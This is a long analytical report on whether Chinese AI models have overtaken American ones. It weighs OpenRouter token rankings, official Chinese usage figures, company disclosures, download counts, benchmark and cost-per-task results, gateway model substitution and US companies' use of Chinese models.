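However, spending measures only what customers pay, which can be far less than what the work is worth to them. Suppose a company would pay up to $100 to have a bug fixed, and one model fixes it for $5 and another for 10 cents. If the company switches to the cheaper model, it gets the same repair for 98% less. Quartz reported that the start-up Lindy made a similar switch, moving all its Claude requests to DeepSeek, and saw its costs "crash to the ground", in its chief executive's words. After OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, use of the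 model grew far more than spending on it.

PitchBook argues that the cheapest prices are below the cost of running the models and that investors cover the difference. If so, low spending on those models partly reflects the subsidy and doesn't necessarily mean they have little value. Independent hosts, however, have little reason to sell below cost.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of value. Codesota points out that agents that choose cheap models may leave the people who use their results to deal with wrong answers.

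Opus 5.5 earned 26 times as much revenue as Hy4 flash while processing a quarter as many tokens, so the revenue gap comes entirely from its higher price. The gap is poor evidence that the work Opus did was worth 26 times as much, but the spending chart shows that many customers still consider expensive American models worth the extra money for some of their work.

### What Chinese developers earn

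The money spent on Chinese models often goes to companies that host the models rather than to their developers. Vantage estimates that DeepSeek's own servers processed 6.16 trillion tokens on 27 November. DeepSeek's two listed models averaged 16.2 trillion tokens a day that week, so DeepSeek probably handled less than two-fifths of their traffic. Other hosts handled the rest and were paid for it.

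Tencent's own servers seem to handle nearly all the traffic to its models. According to Vantage, they processed 4.59 trillion tokens that day, while Hy4 flash averaged 3.8 trillion a day. OpenRouter lists only two hosts for Hy4 preview, Tencent Cloud and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, and one of them handles 94.7% of the model's tokens.

DeepSeek's income from OpenRouter is probably small for the company behind the most-used model. 刘 gives a September rate of about $0.006 per million tokens for V4.1 Flash. At that rate, DeepSeek would have earned about $37,000 from its own servers on 27 November, or $13.5 million over a year. The rate may be too low for the full mix of prompts and completions, but even at five times as much, the annual total would be less than $70 million.

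Some of that comes from people in China, who can use OpenRouter too. The amount excludes what foreign customers pay Chinese developers directly, which could be much more.

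## Usage measured outside OpenRouter

Most AI use bypasses OpenRouter. Counts of this other use put China ahead on some measures and the United States ahead on others.

### Tokens used within China

People and companies in China use far more tokens than OpenRouter processes. Zhu reports in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* that Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, told reporters on 24 March 2026 that the country had used more than 140 trillion tokens a day so far that month, or about 980 trillion a week. OpenRouter's 27 trillion in the April week was equal to less than 3% of that weekly figure, and the listed Chinese models' 12.96 trillion was equal to about 1.3%.

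OpenRouter's traffic isn't a 3% sample of China's, though. The official figure covers use inside China, while most of OpenRouter's customers are elsewhere.

Most of China's tokens that spring appear to have come from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. ByteDance disclosed in April that its Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026). If the national total was still close to 140 trillion, ByteDance accounted for about six-sevenths of it. Yang, who teaches strategy at the business school CEIBS, names AI-generated video as the main driver and writes that a single video can use tens of millions of tokens. At 10 million, one video would use as many tokens as 30 of the ten-call software repairs in the earlier example. Yang doesn't break down ByteDance's total, so the share from video is unclear.

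A newer national figure is much higher. *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), in the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, reports that China was using more than 500 trillion tokens a day by June. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave this as the latest figure on 17 November.

The June figure probably includes kinds of use that the March figure left out. If both covered the same kinds, total usage would have grown more than 3.5-fold between March and June. ByteDance's own figure rose only to 180 trillion, so everyone else's combined use would have grown 16-fold, from about 20 trillion to 320 trillion. OpenRouter's weekly traffic less than doubled between late March and early June. 人民日报 doesn't name the body that did the counting or define what it counted.

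The figures for 2025 also depend heavily on what is counted. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives an official total of 21,100 trillion tokens for the year. Models on China's public clouds, where companies rent computing power and access to models, processed only 1,944 trillion, or 9% of that total, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). The rest presumably came from sources such as developers' own apps and companies' private servers.

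The official total is also hard to reconcile with the official daily figures. Daily use reportedly rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end. If it grew exponentially at a steady rate, the total for the year would be only 8,000 or 9,000 trillion. Either most of the growth came early in the year, or the annual total covers more than the daily figures do.

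### What the largest companies disclose

Google's API traffic (requests that programs send directly to its models) reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was 40% more than three months earlier. The table shows this traffic as a daily rate, alongside ByteDance's June figure and Yang's older figures for OpenAI and Microsoft.

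| Company | Date | Tokens a day | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | First half of 2025 | 2.8 trillion (over 500 trillion in total) | API traffic |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | API traffic |
| Google | October 2026 | 46 trillion | API traffic |
| ByteDance | June 2026 | 180 trillion | Doubao models, apparently including use in ByteDance's own apps |
| OpenRouter | October 2026 | 25 trillion | All requests through OpenRouter |

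The figures for OpenAI and Microsoft are more than a year old, and both companies probably process far more now. Even in October 2025, OpenAI's API handled about 60 trillion tokens a week, nearly ten times what OpenRouter processed in the first week of December.

ByteDance's total is almost four times Google's, but it seems to cover much more than API traffic. In 2025 ByteDance's cloud business handled about 960 trillion tokens, or 49.5% of the tokens on China's public clouds. In mid-2025 all of ByteDance's models together were processing somewhat less than 18 trillion tokens a day, or about 6,500 trillion a year at that rate. Cloud customers therefore accounted for only about 15% of the total.

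If that share was unchanged in June 2026, ByteDance's cloud customers used about 27 trillion tokens a day. Google's API processed about 33 trillion a day in July, judging by the 40% growth that followed. Google may therefore have been slightly ahead in sales to outside customers, although ByteDance's headline figure was several times larger. The comparison is rough because ByteDance's mix of customers could have changed a lot in a year.

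The counts are also hard to compare or add up. When OpenRouter forwards a request to Google, the same tokens can appear in both companies' totals. Microsoft's and OpenAI's totals may also overlap, because Microsoft's cloud offers OpenAI's models. The companies use different tokenizers and may count cached tokens differently, and a token of video is a different unit from a token of text.

OpenRouter carried an estimated 3% or so of Google's API traffic in March and April. Codesota counted about 10.15 trillion tokens processed by Google's models on OpenRouter over about 22 days in those months. Yang puts Google's API traffic at about 14 trillion tokens a day in the last quarter of 2025, which would be 308 trillion over 22 days. OpenRouter's share would be smaller if Google's API traffic had grown by the spring. The six Chinese developers in Codesota's count did not include ByteDance.

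OpenRouter's token volume has grown much faster than Google's API traffic. In early December 2025, OpenRouter processed less than a trillion tokens a day, about 6% of Google's API traffic. By October 2026, it processed 55% as much as Google's API. Agents account for much of this growth, so OpenRouter's share of customers has probably risen much less.

### Vercel's gateway

Customers of Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, have also turned to Chinese models through its gateway to AI models. DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens began to rise in May and June, 华侨网 reports.

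The start-up Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. Within a week, the model's daily token use on Vercel had grown about 27-fold and the number of customers using it about 80-fold, according to Harpreet Arora, who heads Vercel's agent infrastructure. Average token use per customer therefore fell by about two-thirds, which is consistent with many new customers just trying the model out.

Arora says price played a key part. The release also came soon after US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks, according to *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026). Some of Vercel's customers may have been looking to replace those American models.

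Vercel's figures come from a different set of customers and support the trend on OpenRouter. But they cover individual models, so they don't show whether Chinese models as a group lead on Vercel.

### Downloads of open-weight models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads by people and programs, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million, but Chinese models overtook them in late July 2025.

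A download in these data is any request for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Hugging Face supplied monthly figures for the leading developers up to 10 July 2025, and Lambert and Brand have recorded daily totals since then. They filtered unusual spikes out of the older data but not the newer. The method changed just before China took the lead, but this is unlikely to explain a gap that had grown to 428 million by March.

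A model's download count can differ enormously from its use. A company that downloads a DeepSeek model once and runs it on its own servers would add only one download, even if it used the model to answer a million requests a day. Another company's automated software test that downloads a small Qwen model 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads in a month. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems and note that automated downloads particularly inflate the figures for small models.

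Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads, while the models at the top of OpenRouter's ranking are usually far larger. Six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the tracked models from six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

China's lead in downloads comes entirely from Alibaba. Its Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, so all other Chinese models together had about 210 million, far fewer than the American total. By contrast, among the popular open-weight models on OpenRouter in January 2026, the Chinese developers with the largest shares of tokens were DeepSeek (31.1%) and Xiaomi (27.2%). Lambert and Brand write that the available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. This is true when they group models by country, but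 the correlation is much weaker when they group them by company.

Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size at the same time after release. Among large models, two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times their targets. DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target, although it made OpenRouter's weekly list in March. Few people have the hardware to run a model of that size, and someone who pays a host to run it doesn't need to download it.

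Derivatives, which are new models made by adapting an existing one, are better evidence of active use than downloads because they take some work to produce. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and nearly all of that 70% came from Qwen. Programmers who adapt models evidently prefer Qwen, even if automated tests exaggerate its downloads.

None of this shows how Chinese models compare with GPT, Claude or Gemini, which nobody can download. In January 2026, Chinese models already had 72.7% of the tokens among OpenRouter's ten leading open-weight models, but they didn't pass American models in the newspaper's totals until weeks later.

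### People who use chatbots

The United States leads by number of users. Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by October 2026, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) also reports the milestone, citing Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of the year, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Gemini's total alone is 2.6 times as high. It is also higher than the number of people in China who used any generative AI in December 2025. The official estimate was just over 600 million, up 142% in a year, according to Chan's *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI* (2026).

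These totals partly reflect where people can use each app. Gemini and ChatGPT are not officially available in mainland China, while Doubao's users are mostly there. Gemini's lead therefore doesn't mean that people chose it over Doubao where both were available.

Kimi, the chatbot from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, is available in both countries. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that people downloaded it more than 930,000 times in the week after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, three times as many as the week before. About 86,000 of those downloads were in the United States, where downloads rose 387%, according to Chan and O'Brien. Demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. By comparison, Gemini gained an average of nearly 7 million monthly users each week over the past year.

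More than 200 million people use the Doubao app every day, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). ByteDance's 180 trillion daily tokens would come to about 900,000 for each of them, far more than anyone uses chatting with a bot. Most of the tokens must come from other uses, such as video, agents and business software.

The app also earns little for its size. 凤凰网科技 cites a report that the app's daily revenue was below 1 million yuan in the first half of 2026, mostly from commissions on online sales. That is less than 0.005 yuan per daily user.

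### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | What it counts | Who is missing | Which country leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's ranking | Tokens sent through one gateway | People who use chatbots or developers' services directly | China, by 6 to 1 among listed models in the newest week |
| Vercel's gateway | Tokens and customers of individual models | Customers of other platforms | Unknown, but some Chinese models have gained quickly |
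| China's official total | Tokens used within China | Everyone outside China | No comparable American total |
| Company disclosures | Tokens processed by one company's models | Customers of other companies and, for Google, users of its own apps | ByteDance has the highest figure, but Google may lead in sales to outside customers |
| Hugging Face downloads | Requests for the files of open-weight models | Users of proprietary models, and people who pay a host | China, by 1.6 to 1 |
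| New derivatives | Adapted versions of open-weight models | People who use models without adapting them | China, with 70% in February 2026 |
| Chatbot users | People who use an app in a given month | Programmers and companies that use models through an API | United States |

OpenRouter, Vercel and Hugging Face agree mostly because programmers use all three. Programmers can try a new model on any of them within minutes, and many run agents that use large numbers of tokens. Yang quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented" in the agent workflows of American companies. OpenRouter benefits from such customers, but the rapid growth on Vercel's gateway makes his claim more credible.

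The American lead in number of users comes from ordinary chatbot users outside China, who are numerous but add few tokens. If each of Gemini's billion monthly users exchanged 10,000 tokens a month with the app, the monthly total would be 10 trillion tokens. At its October rate, OpenRouter processed that many in less than ten hours. Chinese models could therefore lead by a wide margin in tokens on OpenRouter even if most people outside China have never used a Chinese chatbot.

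OpenRouter's ranking understates how much people use Chinese models in China, even though it exaggerates how far those models have spread among users elsewhere. Users in China have made ByteDance the largest processor of tokens in the table of company figures, yet it has little presence on OpenRouter. By June, more than 200 companies were each using over a trillion tokens a year on ByteDance's cloud, twice as many as at the end of 2025.

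Whether Chinese models lead outside China depends mostly on companies that buy directly from American developers. Google's API processed about 323 trillion tokens a week in October, nearly four times the 86.7 trillion that listed Chinese models processed on OpenRouter in the week of 5–11 October. To match Google alone, Chinese models would have needed to process another 236 trillion tokens a week outside OpenRouter. ByteDance processes several times that amount, but probably mostly for users in China. American developers therefore probably still process more API tokens than Chinese developers do for customers outside China.

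That estimate could be wrong if companies outside China are running Chinese open-weight models themselves at very large scale. Such a company may appear in the data as a single download, or not at all if it got the files from somewhere other than Hugging Face.

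## Tests of quality and of tokens used per task

Usage counts can't separate useful work from repeated attempts, because customers' tasks differ. A controlled test gives every model the same tasks, so testers can compare how many each one gets right and how many tokens it uses.

### Where Chinese models rank

刘 reports that the highest-scoring Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked eleventh, 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

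The index is a weighted average of nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter. In the largest knowledge-work test, models write reports and other documents for simulated business projects with thousands of source files. In the largest coding test, they modify open-source software and get no credit for a change that fails any essential check. The general category includes 3,000 factual questions, and part of the score depends on how rarely a model makes up an answer.

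The tests are mostly in English, so the index is weak evidence of how well the models work in Chinese. Claude, GPT and Gemini models grade the business documents. Artificial Analysis uses several graders to reduce bias toward any one model family, but none of them is a Chinese model.

The gap seems to have grown since the summer. In July, Kimi K3 came third with 57 points, only three fewer than Claude Fable 5 had scored in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But the index has changed several times, and a change of tests can widen the gap by itself. At the end of April, GPT-5.5 had 60 points and Kimi K2.6 had 54 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). By June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had switched to a new version of the index, on which the same two models scored 55 and 43, doubling the gap between them from 6 points to 12.

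Some press reports give a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at about 3% in October. These percentages depend on how hard the tests are. If two models score 96% and 98% on an easy test, the gap looks tiny, even though the first makes twice as many mistakes.

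### The most used models and the best ones

The most used models are rarely the ones with the highest scores. Claude Fable 5.2 was not among the ten most used models on OpenRouter in the week of 23–29 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring Chinese model, was eighth. The top four models came from DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai and were all called "Flash", a name developers usually give to their faster and cheaper versions.

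The pattern was similar in June. DeepSeek V4 Flash led the ranking for the sixth week in a row with 4.66 trillion tokens, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was seventh with 2.11 trillion, according to Song (宋, 2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, the most of any open-weight model, and V4 Flash scored about 40. But GLM-5.2 was less than two weeks old, and its use had just grown by 66%.

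Song quotes the analyst Azeem Azhar as saying that nobody needs a Nobel laureate to copy a number from a receipt into a spreadsheet. For simple work, a higher score on a difficult test may be worth nothing to the customer.

Cheap models have also improved quickly. DeepSeek's July update of V4 Flash scored 50 for quality, one point less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

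### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three Chinese models in 2026. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out the previous December.

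The table shows percentage scores for six of the tests. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. SWE-Bench Verified uses real problems from open-source software, and CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
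| CTF-Archive | 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 95.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

The Chinese models nearly matched the American ones in mathematics and on the science questions, but were far behind on PortBench. CAISI combines such results by estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it 93% of the time.

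Both developers had published better results. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

PortBench is private, so its answers are unlikely to have been in any model's training data, but Z.ai and DeepSeek also can't check the result. CAISI says it chose its set of tests before seeing any scores.

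CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented an earlier CAISI evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to treat CAISI's findings with caution, but it has also published results that favor Chinese models. In the earlier evaluation, from September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed on both cost and performance. In 2026, it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

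The third test covered only hacking ability. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% for turning known software flaws into working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24% and the top American models averaged 76.2%. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

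The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models with such tasks than these scores suggest. Few OpenRouter customers choose a model for this kind of work, so PortBench is a better guide to what most of them need.

### Tokens used on the same tasks

Two models can get similar scores with very different numbers of tokens. In Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, the two models scored 40 and 39 in September. DeepSeek's model used an average of 89,000 output tokens per task and xAI's Grok used 27,000. Reasoning tokens made up most of the difference, with 63,000 for DeepSeek and 10,000 for Grok.

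Artificial Analysis uses the token counts that each model's provider reports, so part of the difference could come from the tokenizers. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) cites OpenAI's average of about 1.33 tokens per word. If Grok's tokenizer had that average, DeepSeek's would have to average about 4.4 tokens per word, nearly one per letter, to explain the whole difference. So DeepSeek's model almost certainly wrote much more text.

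But Chinese models do not always use more tokens. Ding and colleagues gave agents running on models available in May 2025 tasks such as finding the nearest pizza shop or summarizing a news article. The table shows the average number of tokens per task, including prompts.

| Model | Country | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | China | 71,615 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 78,480 |
| GPT-4o mini | US | 90,148 |
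| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 166,232 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 709,008 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | US | 877,463 |

The averages may not cover the same mix of tasks, since the totals imply about 158 runs for DeepSeek V3 and 55 for Claude. All these models are also old. But the results are a good reason not to assume that Chinese models are wordier in general.

Whether a model uses fewer tokens than its predecessor can also depend on the test. Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than Kimi K2.6 on the whole index. But on the business projects, it used 120,000 per task, up from 42,000, and took 83 turns instead of 54, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

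### Could extra tokens explain the Chinese lead?

The number of calls affects a model's OpenRouter ranking more than the length of its answers does, because an agent resends earlier text with every call. In the hypothetical software repair described earlier, model A needs ten calls. Suppose model B needs fifteen for the same repair because its first fix fails a test.

| Model | Calls | Prompt tokens | Completion tokens | Total |
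|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 325,000 | 5,000 | 330,000 |
| B | 15 | 675,000 | 7,500 | 682,500 |

Model B makes 50% more calls than model A but uses about twice as many tokens. If each model made a million such repairs in a week, the ranking would show 0.68 trillion tokens for B and 0.33 trillion for A, even though both had done the same amount of work.

Longer reasoning would have a much smaller effect. If model A wrote three times as much in each of its ten calls, and the agent did not resend the extra reasoning, its total would rise by 3%, to 340,000 tokens. The threefold difference in output tokens between DeepSeek and Grok therefore doesn't imply a threefold difference in the total tokens used for the ranking.

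In the week of 30 November to 6 December, the listed Chinese models processed 6.2 times as many tokens as the American ones. If all the Chinese models used twice as many tokens as the American ones for the same work, they would still have done about three times as much work. If they used 3.3 times as many, the ratio between DeepSeek and Grok, they would have done almost twice as much.

The Chinese lead is less certain where the token counts are closer. In Codesota's count by developer from March and April, Chinese models led by only 1.4 to 1, so American models would have done more work if Chinese models used twice as many tokens per task. The near tie in requests in the latest week also suggests that the gap in work is smaller than the gap in tokens, although requests don't measure finished tasks either.

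A constant difference in tokens per task can't explain why the Chinese lead grew. From mid-March to the latest week, the listed Chinese total rose 28-fold and the American total about 6.5-fold. For tokens per task to explain that gap, Chinese models' use would have to have risen more than fourfold relative to American models', and no test shows a change close to that size.

### Cost per task

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used more than three times as many output tokens as Grok 4.5, but it cost 27 cents per task compared with $1.04 for Grok 4.5 because its price per token was lower. The table shows Artificial Analysis's figures for four models from the summer.

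| Model | Country | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 56 | $1.80 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 44 | $0.04 |

Kimi K3 was only slightly cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04 and scored higher. In August, after OpenAI cut its prices, GPT-5.6 Luna was nearly as capable as the updated DeepSeek V4 Pro and cost less per task, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. But V4 Flash cost about 60% less than Luna, partly because DeepSeek charged so little for cached prompts.

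Reports sometimes present the cost of one task as the cost of the whole test. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gives three cents as the price of a full set of tests. That is almost certainly the average cost of a single task, because running the whole index on V4.1 Flash cost $477.

### Whether customers get the model they ask for

Test scores are useful to customers only if customers get the same model that the testers used. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and ran them on its own cloud servers, but OpenRouter may send a customer's request to any of several hosts. In August, Artificial Analysis began publishing an index of how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves.

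A service that resells access can also substitute a different model. Lin, Wan and colleagues checked ten such services in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (April 2026). They first used the developers' own services to ask 24 models 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, requesting numbered reasoning steps and a final answer. They trained software to recognize each model from features such as correctness and the number and length of the steps. They then asked the same models questions through the reselling services.

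The software recognized GPT-5 in 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service. At three gateways, it recognized GPT-5 in 13%, 35% and 48% of answers, which suggests that customers often received a different model. The researchers also held 25-turn conversations in which they told a model its favorite toy, later changed the toy, and asked about it at the end. Some gateways' models failed to recall the toy far more often than the originals, possibly because the gateways had truncated the conversation. One gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

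OpenRouter was probably among the ten gateways. Lin and colleagues disguised the names, but "o\*er" fits OpenRouter, and they cite its documentation. On "o\*er", the software recognized GPT-5 as often as on OpenAI's own service, and the bill for GPT-4o matched the published price. The gateway's reported prompt tokens for the GPT-4o conversations were within 0.5% of OpenAI's count, which is reassuring for a ranking based on such counts. The software recognized Claude Sonnet 4 less often than on Anthropic's service, by ten percentage points, but the test can't show whether the cause was a different model or different settings.

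The gateway tests covered only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so they don't show whether customers who ask for a DeepSeek or Qwen model receive it. A gateway has less to gain from replacing a model that is already cheap, but a host could still save money by running a compressed version.

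## Company cases and surveys

Some American companies have publicly described which Chinese models they use and what for. The most detailed accounts concern Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three gave documents and briefings to two committees of the US House of Representatives, whose Republican chairs published a report on 20 November 2026.

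### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on the servers of US-based providers, and Airbnb told the committees that it had not paid any Chinese developer.

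Airbnb now describes its use of Chinese models more cautiously. In October 2025, chief executive Brian Chesky said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). After the House investigation began, Airbnb told CNBC that its use of Chinese models was "limited" and that its AI work ran mainly on American ones, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. Both statements could be true if Airbnb uses Qwen mostly for support and American models for most other work, though 330,000 tasks a day is well beyond a trial.

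Airbnb's Chesky called Qwen "fast and cheap". Lung reports in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models* that Airbnb says its AI agent can now handle 70% of customer service tickets. That figure doesn't show how much Airbnb saves by using Qwen instead of an American model.

Even a deployment of this size would hardly affect OpenRouter's token rankings. If each of the 330,000 daily tasks used 10,000 tokens, Airbnb would use 3.3 billion tokens a day, about a ten-thousandth of OpenRouter's traffic in early December.

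DoorDash has tried far more Chinese models, with its engineers downloading or evaluating models from at least six Chinese developers. The company deployed 25 model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning each cost at least $5,000 to run. That could total as little as $125,000, so the number of families is better evidence of wide experimentation than of heavy use.

DoorDash gave lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot. Andy Fang, DoorDash's co-founder and technology chief, said the model was "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", according to *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026). But DoorDash's AI research lab reported that Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both beat the Anthropic models it had used before and cost less (Quartz, 2026). DoorDash could therefore also have saved money by moving to a newer American model.

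Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a Chinese model from Moonshot. It released Composer 2 in March 2026 and said it could perform about as well as top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The public learned of the connection to Kimi only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A ranking that sorts models by developer would still count Composer 2 as American.

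The start-up Lindy, which moved its Claude requests to DeepSeek, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have also said publicly that they switched to Chinese models to reduce costs. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to manage email, documents and a calendar, then switched to Kimi K3 for many tasks within days of its release. He told Chan and O'Brien that K3 "just seems snappier" than Claude Fable. His personal choice doesn't show which models Mozilla uses.

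Sataua points out that few companies disclose their use of Chinese models, so these cases may not be typical. Executives who have cut their costs also usually have more reason to talk about it than those who tested a Chinese model and rejected it. The cases don't show that companies are abandoning American models altogether. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Sataua that a company might well use an open-source model for one task and Claude for another.

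### Counting companies instead of tokens

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, estimated that an American start-up pitching to investors with open-weight models had about an 80% chance of using Chinese ones, according to the newsletter Memorandum. This is widely repeated as 80% of all start-ups, but the estimate covers only those using open-weight models. If a quarter of start-ups used open-weight models, 80% of those would be 20% of all start-ups.

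Casado's estimate was one investor's impression, not a survey, but eWeek presents the 80% figure as a16z research and applies it to developers worldwide who use open-source tools.

Ramp's figure for July is much lower, at 6.1% of customers that spent money on AI. Chinese models could still have a large share of tokens, because a few companies can use far more tokens than all the others.

In a hypothetical example, 100 companies each use 1 billion tokens a month on American models. Ten of them also run agents on Chinese models, which use another 20 billion tokens a month per company. The table uses average prices from April, which were $4.45 per million tokens for American developers' models and $0.89 for Chinese developers' models.

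| Measure | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use them | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Tokens | 100 billion (33%) | 200 billion (67%) |
| Spending | $445,000 (71%) | $178,000 (29%) |

A survey of these companies would correctly show that all of them used American models and only a tenth used Chinese ones, even though OpenRouter's ranking would accurately show that Chinese models had processed twice as many tokens as American ones.

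The wording of a survey question matters just as much. If a survey asked DoorDash which AI developers it paid, the company could truthfully leave out every Chinese one, but if it asked which models DoorDash had deployed, the answer would have to include 25 Chinese model families. A company whose programmers use Composer 2 might list nothing Chinese in answer to either question because nobody there knows that the model is based on Kimi.

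Survey answers also depend on who responds. Engineers can download an open-weight model without a contract or an invoice, so a finance director may not know about it. Similarly, IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the House committees said spending figures could reveal little about how widely companies use these models.

### The House report

The two chairs, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, began their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and wrote to DoorDash in July. American companies are free to use Chinese models, according to a CNBC passage quoted on Slashdot, so the investigation was about whether doing so is wise and whether Congress should limit it.

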